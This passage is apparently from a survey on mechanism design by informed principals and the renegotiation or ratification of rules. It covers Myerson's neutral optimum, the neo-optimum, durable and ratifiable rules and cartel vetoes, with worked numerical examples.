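If b is less than 1/2, separation is the only equilibrium. At b = 2/5, for example, pooling would pay 1.4, and a high-productivity worker would rather propose the safe menu and get 1.5. If b is more than 1/2, there are many equilibria. At b = 3/4, pooling at 1.75 is an equilibrium, but so is separation, even though it is worse for both types. A worker who expects separation might want to propose a wage of 1.75, but the employer might take this unexpected proposal as a sign of low productivity and refuse. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this inference because Bayes' rule doesn't restrict beliefs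 after a proposal that neither type makes in equilibrium.

Maskin and Tirole (1992), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II*, study problems of this kind, called common-values problems, in which the agents care directly about what the principal knows. Nishimura (2019) summarizes their main result in *Informed Principal Problems in Bilateral Trading*. They start from the safe mechanism that is best for the principal, which in the job market is the least-cost separating menu. If there is at least one belief that gives every type some probability and under which no other mechanism improves on this one, the equilibria are exactly the feasible outcomes that are at least as good as it for every type.

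This leaves a wide range of predictions, and in some settings perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out almost nothing. In *Informed Information Design*, Skreta and Koessler (2022) study a principal who chooses how to disclose information. They note that sufficiently pessimistic beliefs can deter any deviation in some of these problems. Equilibria supported by such beliefs conflict with the usual assumption in mechanism design that the designer can steer the players to her preferred equilibrium. If pooling is better for a worker whatever her productivity, it is hard to see why she would propose separation.

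Myerson looks for mechanisms that a principal could reasonably settle on when her types disagree. The easiest case is a *strong solution*, a mechanism that is both safe and undominated. A mechanism is undominated if no other feasible mechanism is at least as good for every type and better for some. In the job market, separation is a strong solution when b is less than 1/2. When b is more than 1/2, there is no strong solution. Separation is still safe, but pooling dominates it, and pooling is not safe because an employer who learned that the worker's productivity was low would be paying her more than she produces.

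For problems like this, Myerson defines a *neutral optimum*. He considers every theory of which payoffs the principal's types could reasonably object to, or block, as long as the theory meets four conditions:

- If it blocks some payoffs, it also blocks any that are lower for every type.
- If it blocks some payoffs, it also blocks any that are close enough to them.
- Adding new options to the problem never unblocks anything.
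- It never blocks a strong solution.

A neutral optimum is a feasible mechanism that no such theory blocks. Myerson proves that one exists under some technical assumptions, such as finitely many types and outcomes, and that it is always an equilibrium. But the definition involves comparisons across different problems, and neutral optima are notoriously hard to compute. Most later researchers developed other solutions for particular classes of problems.

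### Neologisms and the neo-optimum

Mylovanov and Tröger's *neo-optimum* is an attempt to keep the advantages of the neutral optimum in a form that is easier to use. It builds on an idea from the economist Joseph Farrell. A *neologism* is an unexpected proposal together with a belief that makes sense of it. The proposal must be feasible given that belief, and at least one type must strictly gain from it. The belief must also satisfy three conditions:

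- It gives no probability to types who would lose from the proposal.
- It leaves the relative likelihood of the types who strictly gain as it was before.
- It may reduce the probability of types who are indifferent, but not raise it relative to those who gain.

In the earlier job market example with b = 3/4, if the employer expects separation, the pooling contract is a neologism. Both types gain from it, so the employer has no reason to change his belief, and at that belief he can afford a wage of 1.75.

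There is also a neologism against pooling. Suppose a worker proposes a wage of 2 with a task level of 0.3. A low-productivity worker would get 1.7, less than her 1.75 from pooling, while a high-productivity worker would get 1.85. The employer should conclude that productivity is high and can then afford the wage. Every feasible outcome at b = 3/4 faces some neologism, so a theory that accepted only neologism-proof outcomes would predict no outcome.

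Earlier researchers responded by limiting which neologisms count. Mylovanov and Tröger allow all neologisms but do not require neologism-proof payoffs to be feasible. A feasible outcome is a neo-optimum if it gives every type at least as much as some limit of neologism-proof payoffs.

To see how this works, consider payoffs of 1.5 for a low-productivity worker and 1.76 for a high-productivity one. These are not feasible at b = 3/4, because no contract that the employer would accept at that belief gives a high-productivity worker more than 1.75. But they are neologism-proof:

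- A proposal that attracts only high-productivity workers must not give a low-productivity worker more than 1.5. With wages capped at 2, it therefore needs a task level of at least 0.5, which leaves a high-productivity worker with at most 1.75.
- A proposal that attracts only low-productivity workers reveals that productivity is low, so it can't pay them more than 1.
- A proposal that attracts both leaves b at 3/4, and a high-productivity worker can't get more than 1.75 at that belief.

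The same argument works with 1.751 or 1.7501 in place of 1.76, so payoffs of 1.5 and 1.75 are a limit of neologism-proof payoffs. Pooling gives a low-productivity worker more than this and a high-productivity worker the same, so it is a neo-optimum. Separation is not a neo-optimum, because the pooling contract is a neologism against any payoffs close to or below those from separation.

The neo-optimum is therefore separation when b is less than 1/2 and pooling when b is greater. At exactly 1/2, a high-productivity worker gets 1.5 either way, and every outcome on the line between separation and pooling is a neo-optimum. As b rises past 1/2, a low-productivity worker's predicted payoff jumps from 1 to 1.5, although the employer's belief has barely changed.

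Mylovanov and Tröger defend their definition of a neo-optimum, which compares an outcome with payoffs that nobody can get, on the grounds that it relaxes neologism-proofness just enough to satisfy Myerson's four conditions. They prove that every neutral optimum is a neo-optimum, so a neo-optimum exists whenever Myerson's existence proof applies. If there is only one neo-optimum, it is also the only neutral optimum. The proof uses composition-closedness to show that there is never a neologism against a strong solution. If there were, the principal could offer a menu containing both. Some type would do better with this menu and none would do worse, which contradicts the requirement that a strong solution be undominated.

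### When private information costs the proposer nothing

In the job market with b below 1/2, a high-productivity worker would get 2 instead of 1.5 if the employer knew her productivity, because she would not need to do tasks that produce nothing. A worker who could commit to a contract before learning her own productivity would choose pooling, because her expected payoff is 1 + b under pooling and 1 + b/2 under separation.

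The cost arises because the employer cares directly about the worker's productivity. In *private-values* problems, the principal's information affects only her own payoff from each outcome. Maskin and Tirole (1990) study this case in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal. I*.

Suppose a seller's cost of giving up a good is either $0 or $40, and a buyer is equally likely to value it at $50 or $80. The $0 seller does best by charging $50, which earns her $50 for certain, because charging $80 would earn her only $40 on average. The $40 seller does best by charging $80, which earns her $20 on average, because charging $50 would earn her only $10. The buyer can therefore infer the seller's cost from the price, but he decides whether to buy by comparing the price only with his own valuation, so the seller loses nothing by revealing her cost.

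Beliefs can still matter when values are private, because a principal may propose a mechanism in which she herself will act later, and the agents then have to guess what she will do. She may even benefit from hiding her type. Agents who don't know it will accept a contract that is good enough on average, so one type of principal can offer terms slightly worse than refusing if another type offers terms slightly better. Maskin and Tirole analyze the principal's types as traders who exchange slack in the agents' constraints.

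In *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, Mylovanov and Tröger (2014) show that the principal's private information does not distort the outcome when values are private, types are independent and players can pay each other money. Every type of principal can propose the contract that would have been best for her on average before she learned her type. Theorists can find this contract by ordinary optimization, which is much easier than analyzing the whole signaling game.

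In a working version of the same paper, Mylovanov and Tröger (2013) also ask when it makes no difference whether the agents know the principal's type. A sufficient condition is that each agent's payoff from every outcome moves in a single direction as their type rises. The buyer above meets this condition, since a higher valuation never makes any outcome worse for him.

The condition fails when one of two business partners proposes how to end the partnership. The more a partner values the business, the more he gains from buying the other's share and the less he gains from selling his own. In the best contract for the proposer, the other partner pays a fee and provisionally receives the whole business. The proposer then decides whether to buy it from him. Finally, she makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to sell the business if she holds it, or to buy it if he does. When her partner decides whether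 to pay the fee, he doesn't know whether she will end up as the buyer or the seller. She is almost always better off than if he knew her valuation.

An informed proposer can sometimes do better still. Kosenok and Severinov study problems in which the players' types are correlated, so one player's report is evidence about another's. Under their conditions, the mechanism's designer can achieve an efficient outcome and keep the entire gain, even if she has private information. Skreta considers an informed seller running an auction. In the basic case, the seller's expected revenue equals the most she could earn by disclosing everything she knows. With common values, disclosure can affect her revenue, and she does best by disclosing nothing.

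### How private values bring the solutions together

For decades, economists used one set of solutions for private-values problems without knowing how it related to Myerson's neutral optimum. Mylovanov and Tröger (2026) settle the question in *Neutral Optimum in Private-Values Settings* by proving that every neutral optimum in these settings is *strongly neologism-proof*. This means that no type of proposer can gain from an alternative proposal as long as the agents' belief rules out types who would strictly lose from it or who already get the most they could. The agents may otherwise believe anything about how likely the remaining types are.

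This test is much more demanding than the one that defines a neo-optimum, and no outcome in the job market passes it. At b = 3/4, an objector could propose a wage of 1.9 and claim that the employer should believe productivity is high with probability 9/10. Both types would gain from the proposal, but nothing about it justifies the more optimistic belief.

With private values, the two tests are equivalent if some rule strictly satisfies all the agents' incentive and participation constraints. The hardest part of the proof is turning an objection with an unjustified belief into a neologism. Because the principal's type doesn't directly affect the agents, they care only about the average of the terms that its possible values would bring. Suppose an objection benefits two types of principal but relies on a belief that gives one of them too much weight. Mylovanov and Tröger transfer part of that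 type's terms, along with the matching share of probability, to the other type. The average stays the same, so the agents still accept. The authors repeat this until the two types have the right relative weights or the second type no longer strictly gains. In both cases, the result is a neologism. The proof for many types is far longer because each transfer can tempt other types to imitate the ones involved.

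The job market doesn't allow this kind of transfer, because the employer cares which type of worker receives which terms. He breaks even if he pays a wage of 2 to a high-productivity worker, but loses 1 if he pays the same wage to a low-productivity worker.

Together with the earlier result on problems with money, the proof implies that every neutral optimum is also best for the principal on average. In these settings, a theorist can therefore use the simplest of these methods without deciding which definition is most convincing.

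### Does the answer depend on the refinement?

With common values, the choice of definition matters a great deal. A rule for discarding some equilibria as unreasonable is called a *refinement*, and the neo-optimum is one of many. The best-known alternative is the *intuitive criterion* of In-Koo Cho and David Kreps. It discards an equilibrium if some type could make a proposal that would benefit her once the agents ruled out every type who was certain to lose by making it. Offering a wage of 2 with a task level of 0.3 is such a proposal, so the criterion discards pooling. Nishimura reports that Maskin and Tirole proved that when only the principal has private information, the best safe mechanism is the only outcome the criterion does not discard.

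| Probability of high productivity | Separation (low, high) | Pooling (both types) | Intuitive criterion | Neo-optimum | Best on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 1, 1.5 | 1.25 | Separation | Separation | Pooling |
| 2/5 | 1, 1.5 | 1.4 | Separation | Separation | Pooling |
| 1/2 | 1, 1.5 | 1.5 | Separation | Either, or any outcome between | Pooling |
| 3/4 | 1, 1.5 | 1.75 | Separation | Pooling | Pooling |

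The intuitive criterion selects separation even when b is 99/100 and pooling would give both types 1.99. Nishimura extends the result to trade between a seller and a buyer who both have private information. If each player's valuation is the sum of a separate effect from each of the two types, only the seller's worst equilibrium payoffs survive the criterion. The surviving outcomes are generally inefficient, and in one of Nishimura's examples the criterion discards an efficient equilibrium.

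Nishimura observes that each approach relies on an imagined speech by the principal. A high-productivity worker would argue against pooling by saying that only someone like her could gain from a contract with tasks. A worker of either type would argue against separation by saying that pooling is better for her whatever her productivity, so the employer should not change his belief. Nishimura does not judge which speech is more convincing.

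There is good reason to doubt the speech against pooling, because it is convincing only if low-productivity workers can still count on a wage of 1.75 after others have started making it. If every high-productivity worker made the speech, the employer would conclude that anyone who still proposed pooling had low productivity, and would pay her no more than 1. A low-productivity worker would then prefer to make the speech herself and get 1.7. The speech would no longer prove high productivity, and at b = 3/4 the employer would lose money by paying a wage of 2. Mylovanov and Tröger note that another refinement, undefeated equilibrium, gives a similar answer to theirs in the classic version of the job market, where workers signal with education.

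Another option is to choose whatever is best for the principal on average, but this depends on how we compare the payoffs of different types. Suppose that a good costs its seller 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer with probability 1/4, and costs 0 and is worth 4 with probability 3/4. If the seller always sells at the average value of 3.5, the two types get 2.5 and 3.5. In another equilibrium, the buyer always pays 3 but receives the good only if the seller's cost is 0, and both types get 3. The first gives the seller 3.25 on average and the second gives her 3. If we multiply all the payoffs of the type with a cost of 1 by 4, no type would behave differently, but the averages become 5.125 and 5.25, so the second equilibrium is now better. The neo-optimum is the first equilibrium in both cases.

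Another approach is to describe every equilibrium instead of choosing a refinement. Koessler and Skreta (2026), in *Informed communication equilibrium*, do this for a principal who chooses only how the players communicate, as the operator of an online platform might. Players can respond to an unexpected communication system by ignoring its messages. An outcome that some system can produce is therefore an equilibrium exactly when it gives each type of principal at least as much as she would get in some equilibrium without communication, given some belief about her type. In one of their examples, the system that is best for the principal on average fails this test. The method does not extend to contracts like those in the job market, because an employer who has agreed to a wage can't ignore it.

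## When will people with private information agree to replace a rule?

An informed principal makes an offer where no rule yet exists, but often a group already has a rule, and somebody suggests a different one after the members have learned their types. Suppose the switch needs everyone's consent. Holmstrom and Myerson show that the members may unanimously abandon an efficient rule, even when the definition of efficiency takes full account of incentives.

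### Six meanings of efficiency

Efficiency can mean six things here, because people can judge a rule at three stages, and for each stage the theorist may or may not require the rule to give people a reason to be honest.

| When people judge the rule | Compared with all feasible rules (classical efficiency) | Compared only with incentive-compatible rules (incentive efficiency) |
| --- | --- | --- |
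| Ex ante | No feasible rule raises one person's average payoff without lowering another's | No incentive-compatible rule does so |
| Interim | No feasible rule helps one type of one person without hurting any type of anyone | No incentive-compatible rule does so |
| Ex post | No feasible rule helps someone at one combination of types without hurting anyone at any combination | No incentive-compatible rule does so |

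Within each column, a rule that passes the ex ante test also passes the other two. For example, an alternative that is better for some types and worse for none is also better on average.

### An efficient rule that people would drop

In Holmstrom and Myerson's example, two people must choose among decisions A, B and C. Person 1 is type 1a or 1b, person 2 is type 2a or 2b, and all four combinations are equally likely. Each person's payoff depends only on the decision and their own type:

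| Decision | 1a | 1b | 2a | 2b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 0 | −8 |

Everyone except 1b likes A best and C least. The highest total payoff comes from choosing A whenever person 1 is 1a, C when the pair is 1b and 2a, and B when the pair is 1b and 2b. But then 2a would claim to be 2b, because he would still get A when facing 1a and would get B instead of C when facing 1b.

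The remedy is to make that claim costly by choosing B when the reports are 1a and 2b:

| | 2a | 2b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | A | B |
| 1b | C | B |

Under this compromise rule, 2a expects 1 whether he lies or not, so he is willing to be honest. The other types expect more from honesty than from lying: 2b expects 1 rather than −3, 1a expects 1.5 rather than 0.5, and 1b expects 6.5 rather than 2. The two people's payoffs add up to 5 on average, the most that any incentive-compatible rule can achieve, so the compromise rule is incentive efficient at all three stages. It fails all three classical tests because it selects B for 1a and 2b, who would both prefer A.

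Suppose both people know their own types and somebody suggests simply choosing A. Type 1a would get 2 instead of 1.5, and both types of person 2 would get 2 instead of 1. Only 1b would object, so the vote for A is unanimous whenever person 1 is 1a, which is half the time. The original rule is still interim efficient because choosing A would hurt 1b, and interim efficiency takes into account every type a person might have been, including types who aren't present to vote.

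The vote also does harm when it fails. Person 2 voted yes, so he knows that person 1 voted no and must be 1b. If he is 2a, he now claims to be 2b and gets B instead of C. Type 1b therefore gets 4 for certain, instead of the 6.5 she could have expected without a vote. The outcome is now A when person 1 is 1a and B when she is 1b, and the average total falls from 5 to 4.5. Much the same would happen without a formal vote if 1a was sure to ask for A, because person 1's silence would then reveal that she was 1b.

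### Durable rules

Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable if it can resist this kind of unanimous rejection. Dutta and Vohra (2001), in *Incomplete Information, Credibility and the Core*, describe the voting game behind the definition. Each person knows only their own type and votes secretly for either the existing rule or an alternative. The alternative replaces the existing rule only if everyone votes for it. People learn the result but not the individual votes, then play under the winning rule. An incentive-efficient rule is durable if, for every possible alternative, this game has a sequential equilibrium (slightly stricter than a perfect Bayesian equilibrium) in which the alternative is rejected.

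If everyone else votes no, one person's vote changes nothing, so universal rejection could count as an equilibrium for any proposal. A rule can therefore fail the durability test only if people vote as though their own vote might decide the outcome. On that assumption, 1a and both types of person 2 in the example would vote for A, so the compromise rule is not durable.

Holmstrom and Myerson prove that efficient durable rules exist. In the example, any durable rule must choose A whenever person 1 is type 1a, since otherwise a proposal to choose A would win. The durable rule with the highest total payoff does this, chooses B when the types are 1b and 2b, and tosses a fair coin between A and C when they are 1b and 2a. Type 2a gets 1 on average from the coin toss, the same as he would get from B, so he has no reason to lie.

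Under this rule, 1a already gets her favorite decision, so only 1b could gain from a change. If person 1 favors a change, person 2 can therefore conclude that he faces 1b. Against 1b, he expects a payoff of 1 from the existing rule whatever his type, and no alternative that gives him at least 1 is better for 1b, so the rule survives. Its average total payoff is 4.625, compared with 5 for the compromise rule.

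### What a yes vote reveals

Under unanimity, a yes vote matters only if everyone else also votes yes. A careful voter therefore asks whether the new rule would be better if everyone else wanted it, which may differ from whether it looks better now.

Serrano and Vohra (2005), in *Information Transmission in Coalitional Voting Games*, give three conditions that a successful replacement must meet. Each type who votes yes must expect at least as much from the new rule as from the old one, given that the others are also yes-voters. The types who vote no must have nothing to gain by voting yes. And the new rule must be incentive compatible among people who believe that only yes-voters are present. A rule that is incentive compatible at the original beliefs can fail this last condition. The compromise rule, for example, stops being incentive compatible once 2a is sure that he faces 1b.

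Person 2 did not need to infer anything about person 1's type to vote for A, because A is his favorite decision whatever that type is. In one of Serrano and Vohra's examples, the outcome does depend on such inference. A seller knows the quality of a good and a buyer does not. Suppose, for illustration, that a high-quality good is worth 60 to the seller and 100 to the buyer, a low-quality good is worth nothing to either, and the two are equally likely. The existing rule is no trade, and the proposal is a sale at 80. If the good is of high quality, both would gain. But a seller with a worthless good would also vote yes, so the buyer learns nothing from the seller's vote and would be paying 80 for something worth 50 to him on average. He votes no. A lower price does not help, because a seller with a high-quality good won't accept less than 60. The no-trade rule therefore stays in place, even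 though both people would be better off trading half the time.

The details of a proposal can change what agreement reveals about people's private information. In two examples from Dutta and Vohra, three consumers are bound by a contract, and consumers 1 and 3 consider leaving it to trade with each other. Consumer 1 knows they are in a first situation, where the contract gives her 1 unit and consumer 3 nothing. Consumer 3 thinks they may be in a second situation, where it gives him 2 units and her nothing. In one example, she offers to share their combined 2 units, keeping slightly more than half. He should refuse, because she would want that deal in either situation. In the other example, she offers him half a unit of a second good that she owns only in the first situation. She could not make this offer in the second situation, so he can safely accept.

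People can learn something from being invited to vote. Serrano and Vohra consider a mediator who first asks people for their types and then decides whether to hold a vote. In their example, two people each have an ordinary or a special type, and the existing rule is very good for them if both are special. The mediator proposes an alternative unless both are special. A special person who is invited to vote can infer that the other is ordinary, in which case the alternative gives her 1.0945 instead of 1.09. An ordinary person learns nothing from the invitation but expects 0.9475 from the alternative instead of 0.925 from the existing rule. Both therefore accept the alternative. Without the mediator, each person's vote can depend only on their own type, so they cannot reject the alternative only when both are special, which is the one case where it is bad. No ordinary vote then replaces the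 existing rule.

### Choosing a rule before or after learning one's type

If the two people in the first example had to choose a rule before learning their types, nobody could persuade both of them to replace the compromise rule with A. Person 1 would expect 4 from the compromise rule and only 1 from A. More generally, no incentive-compatible alternative would be better for one person and no worse for the other. They might still argue over which efficient rule to adopt in the first place, since person 2 would expect 1 from the compromise rule and 1.5 from the durable one.

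*Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* explains that if parties can write complete contracts, the chance to renegotiate can only hurt them ex ante, because they could have written any better outcome into the original contract. Renegotiation can do harm because people's objectives change over time, so the contract that was best at the start may not be best later.

Crawford examines how much of the loss is due to timing. Under the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient deal. By similar reasoning, people who agree on a mechanism before they observe their private information should be able to reach an incentive-efficient outcome. If they already have their information, bargaining over mechanisms reveals some of it, which may prevent them from reaching some of those outcomes. Crawford characterizes these extra restrictions and compares them with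 Holmstrom and Myerson's.

But late agreement does not always have this drawback. Crawford also shows that under at least one set of rules for choosing mechanisms, people who already know their types can achieve the same incentive-efficient outcomes as people who commit before learning them. The first example shows roughly how this could happen. Suppose the two people may vote only on whether to adopt the compromise rule, and B follows if either votes no. Under the compromise rule, type 1a would get 1.5 instead of 1, and 1b would get 6.5 instead of 4. Person 2 would get 1 either way. Everyone is willing to vote yes, whatever their type, so neither person learns anything about the other's type from the vote, and the compromise rule works as intended.

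This procedure works because nobody may suggest A. Half the time, the people involved would have good reason to suggest it, so someone must hold them to the restricted agenda. Commitment is therefore still needed, but to the agenda for choosing a rule rather than to the rule itself.

### When the traders bargain over the rule

Holmstrom and Myerson's voting game does not specify where the alternative rule comes from. In a real negotiation, the parties would make the proposals, and the order of proposals could affect the result. Lagunoff (1995), in *Resilient Allocation Rules for Bilateral Trade*, studies a buyer and a seller who can respond to an existing rule with offers and counter-offers of other mechanisms. A rule is *recursively resilient* if it can survive in a sequential equilibrium of every such finite game, whichever trader makes the first offer.

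Lagunoff finds that interim efficient rules are recursively resilient in this setting, but so are some inefficient ones. Traders may therefore keep a rule even though another would be better for some types and no worse for the rest. The first result is consistent with Holmstrom and Myerson's example because the settings differ. In the example, 1a and person 2 agree completely about the best decision, so either can propose A without arousing suspicion. A buyer and a seller always have opposite interests in the price, which gives each more reason to doubt the other's proposals.

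The concept is useful to a planner who doesn't know how the traders will negotiate. Some rules can emerge only when the seller speaks first and others only when the buyer does, so a planner who assumed one order might choose a rule that the traders would replace.

### Agreements that people still accept after making them

Durability concerns a vote taken before people use a rule, but people may also want to back out after using it and seeing what the others did. *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem* (Green and Laffont, 1987) models two people deciding whether to start a joint venture. Each has private information, and better news for one is also better news for the other. They exchange messages without commitment and sign only when neither wants to change their message after seeing the other's. A decision rule that can result from such a process is *posterior implementable*.

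The usual revelation principle fails here because honest reports can reveal too much. Under the compromise rule, for example, 2a would want to change his report to 2b if he learned that person 1 was 1b. Coarser messages can avoid this problem, but they make the decision less sensitive to what people know.

Suppose two people each observe a number drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The venture is worth θᵢ + θⱼ/2 − 0.75 to person i, where θᵢ is that person's number and θⱼ is the other's. Each says only yes or no, and the venture goes ahead if both say yes. In equilibrium, each says yes when their number is at least 0.4. Someone who hears a yes therefore infers that the other's number is 0.7 on average. A person with exactly 0.4 expects 0.4 + 0.35 − 0.75 = 0 from the venture and is indifferent, while anyone with a higher number wants to proceed. If the other person says no, changing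 one's own message would make no difference. So both are willing to sign.

They may still make a mistake. If both numbers are 0.45, the venture goes ahead and each person loses 0.075. Both would withdraw if they knew each other's numbers, but each thinks the other's is probably higher than 0.45.

Green and Laffont prove that every posterior implementable rule in their setting has a similarly simple form. The probability of starting the venture takes at most two values, apart from borderline cases. On a plot of one person's information against the other's, a descending staircase separates the regions where the two values apply. Each step is placed so that someone on the edge is indifferent given what the other person's message has revealed. Ordinary incentive-compatible rules can vary much more finely. In a small example with two possible observations per person, the rule that maximizes the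 total payoff is not posterior implementable, but letting either person decide alone is, and so is requiring unanimity.

*Mechanism Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation* (Evans and Reiche, 2013) reaches a more encouraging result when only one party has private information and the other can propose new terms afterward. Suppose a firm's headquarters sets a price schedule, a customer places an order, and a salesperson may then offer a different deal. If the salesperson could tell from the order exactly how much the customer valued the product, the salesperson could take all the remaining gains from trade, so customers would understate their demand.

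In equilibrium, each customer instead chooses at random among the orders meant for customers like herself and those with lower valuations. The salesperson can then infer from an order only that her valuation is at least a certain level, and does best by offering the original schedule again. The customer ends up buying what she would have bought if nobody could renegotiate. Evans and Reiche show that this works for essentially any schedule that is implementable with commitment, gives every customer at least the quantity she would get if headquarters set no schedule, and doesn't raise the quantity too steeply with her valuation.

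### Which assumptions matter

| Test a rule must pass | Who suggests a change | What it takes to upset the rule | What people can learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Durability (Holmstrom and Myerson) | A neutral party | Everyone votes yes, and no equilibrium keeps the rule | What a yes vote implies, and what a failed vote implies |
| No equilibrium rejection (Serrano and Vohra) | A neutral party | Everyone in some group votes yes in at least one equilibrium | What a yes vote implies |
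| Recursive resilience (Lagunoff) | Either trader, in any order | The traders agree on another mechanism | What offers and responses imply |
| Posterior implementability (Green and Laffont) | Nobody, since people revise their own messages | One person wants to change a message | What the other person's message implies |

If a neutral party proposes the new rule, the proposal reveals no private information, which avoids the informed principal's problem. Evans and Reiche note that a rule that passes a test with a neutral proposer is robust against every possible alternative, but that the test doesn't describe how parties with their own interests would renegotiate. For the compromise rule, it doesn't matter who proposes A, because person 2 wants it whatever he infers from the proposal. Who proposes matters more when the other side's willingness to accept depends on what the offer reveals.

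Everyone must agree to replace a durable rule, but one dissatisfied person can upset an agreement in Green and Laffont's model of posterior implementability. Green and Laffont point out that people using a durable rule may therefore regret their messages, and that it is not obvious whether every posterior implementable rule is durable. The timing also differs, since their model assumes that people choose the mechanism before they receive their private information.

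Whether a stable rule exists can depend on how stability is defined when there are multiple equilibria. A rule is durable if, for each proposed alternative, it survives in at least one equilibrium. Serrano and Vohra require the rule to survive in every equilibrium, and they also let smaller groups break away. They show that the rules meeting this requirement are exactly those in Dutta and Vohra's *credible core*, the set of rules to which no group has a believable objection. Dutta and Vohra give an example in which no such rule exists, so Holmstrom and Myerson's existence result for durable rules does not extend to this stricter requirement.

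Serrano and Vohra's least obvious assumption is that people have already sent honest reports under the existing rule and cannot revise them after a failed vote. This rules out what happened in Holmstrom and Myerson's example, where 2a learned from the failed vote that he faced 1b and changed his report. Under this assumption, a vote on A would turn the compromise rule into the ideal one, with A for 1a, C for 1b with 2a, and B for 1b with 2b, and the average total would rise to 5.5. But if 2a had expected the vote, he would have reported 2b from the start. The assumption is therefore reasonable for a challenge that nobody foresaw, but much less so for a group whose members know they can reopen the rules. *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (Cramton and Palfrey, 1990) instead centers its analysis on what people learn from a veto.

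## How does the right to refuse a new rule change what can be agreed?

Many agreements bind nobody until everyone has accepted them. If one firm refuses to join a cartel, or one government refuses to sign a trade treaty, all the parties keep dealing with one another as before. The game they then play is called the *default game*.

In simpler problems, refusing has a fixed value, as when a buyer who turns down a seller's offer keeps her money, whatever the seller now thinks of her. When refusal leads to a default game, its value depends on what the other players infer from it. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of an EU-funded project on the subject compares this to a couple who discuss marriage and can't agree. Both are as free as before, but each has learned something about the other, so the relationship doesn't simply go on as it was.

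Refusing a rule can change what others believe about the player who refuses, which can help or hurt that player. Cramton and Palfrey give examples of both. A defendant who refuses to settle a lawsuit may seem to have a strong case, which makes the plaintiff less likely to go to court. A seller who refuses a pricing scheme may seem to place a high value on the object. If the alternative is costly arbitration that needs both sides' consent, the buyer then expects to gain little from arbitration and is less willing to take part, which hurts the seller.

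These models assume that a rejected agreement binds nobody. If a cartel could make its remaining members flood the market whenever a firm refused to join, that firm would always earn zero profit, and beliefs wouldn't matter. But the threat is not credible, because flooding the market would also hurt the remaining members.

### Which inferences from a veto are reasonable?

Cramton and Palfrey assume that an uninformed outsider proposes the new rule, which sets aside the informed principal's problem, and that nobody can renegotiate the rule later, which sets aside the question of durability. A single no vote blocks the new rule, as in the vote that tests durability, but in their model everyone learns who voted no before playing the default game.

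Cramton and Palfrey require the other players to look for an explanation when a player unexpectedly votes no. A *credible veto set* is a group of types such that, if the others believe the vetoer belongs to it, every type in the group does at least as well by vetoing and every type outside it does at least as well by accepting. An incentive-compatible rule is *ratifiable* if, for each player, either no credible veto set exists or there is one whose members are all indifferent between vetoing and accepting. A ratifiable rule always exists, because a rule that reproduces the outcome of the default game is ratifiable.

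Suppose two firms each have a unit cost between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and each knows only its own. The price is 1 minus their total output. In the default game, they choose their outputs at the same time, which economists call Cournot competition. Under a proposed cartel, the firm with the lower cost produces the monopoly output, the other produces nothing, and they divide the revenue in a way that makes honest reports optimal. Cramton and Palfrey's formulas give these expected profits:

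| Firm's own cost | Joins the cartel | Refuses, and the rival learns nothing | Refuses, and the rival infers a cost of at most 0.444 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.188 | 0.172 | 0.198 |
| 0.22 | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.112 |
| 0.444 | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.049 |
| 0.7 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

If the rival learned nothing from a refusal, every type would join. But if the rival takes a refusal as a sign of low costs, it expects the firm to produce a lot and cuts its own output, which makes refusing more profitable. Firms with costs up to 0.444 then prefer to refuse, while firms with higher costs still prefer to join. These low-cost firms are the only credible veto set, and nearly all of them strictly gain from a veto, so the cartel is not ratifiable. *On the Ratifiability of Efficient Cartel Mechanisms in First-Price Auctions* applies the same test to bidding rings and finds that efficient ones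 can also fail it.

Learning from a veto can also make a rule easier to pass. Suppose the two firms consider a rule that sets a small minimum output for any firm that produces at all. A firm with a cost just below 0.83 would make a small profit in the default game but can't profitably produce the minimum, so it would veto the rule if its rival's beliefs stayed the same. But the rival can reasonably infer that the vetoer has the highest possible cost. The rival then produces more, which eliminates the small profit, and no type gains from a veto.

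Whether the monopoly cartel survives depends on how strictly we limit what the rival can believe after a veto. Under the intuitive criterion, the rival can attribute a veto to any type that could gain from it under some belief, which here means any cost up to 0.562. If the rival concludes that the cost is exactly 0.562, it produces enough to deter every type from vetoing, and the cartel survives. Cramton and Palfrey object that a firm with that cost would not want to veto if its rival drew that conclusion, so the belief doesn't explain the veto.

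### A cartel offer that works only if one type refuses it

Cramton and Palfrey look for rules that every type accepts. Celik and Peters (2011) show in *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism* that looking only for such rules can leave out some outcomes that players could reach.

In their example, two firms sell the same good at a price of 1 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are their outputs. Both know that firm 1's unit cost is 0.7. Firm 2's unit cost is 0.65 or 1 with equal probability, and only firm 2 knows which. Let b be the probability firm 1 assigns to firm 2's cost being low, which starts at 1/2.

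We can solve the default game for any b. A high-cost firm 2 produces nothing, because the price can't exceed its cost. A low-cost firm 2 earns (0.35 − q₁ − q₂)q₂, so its best output is (0.35 − q₁)/2. Firm 1 expects its rival to produce bq₂ on average, where q₂ is the output of a low-cost firm 2, so its own best output is (0.3 − bq₂)/2. Together, these two equations give

q₁ = (0.6 − 0.35b)/(4 − b) and q₂ = 0.4/(4 − b).

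Each firm's expected profit is the square of its output.

| Firm 1's belief b | Firm 1's output | Output of a low-cost firm 2 | Firm 1's expected profit | Profit of a low-cost firm 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.022500 | 0.010000 |
| 0.5 | 0.121 | 0.114 | 0.014745 | 0.013061 |
| 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.010000 | 0.015625 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.006944 | 0.017778 |

If firm 1 learns nothing before the default game, its expected payoff is 0.014745. If it learns its rival's cost, it gets 0.0225 half the time and 0.006944 half the time, which averages 0.014722, so the information makes it slightly worse off.

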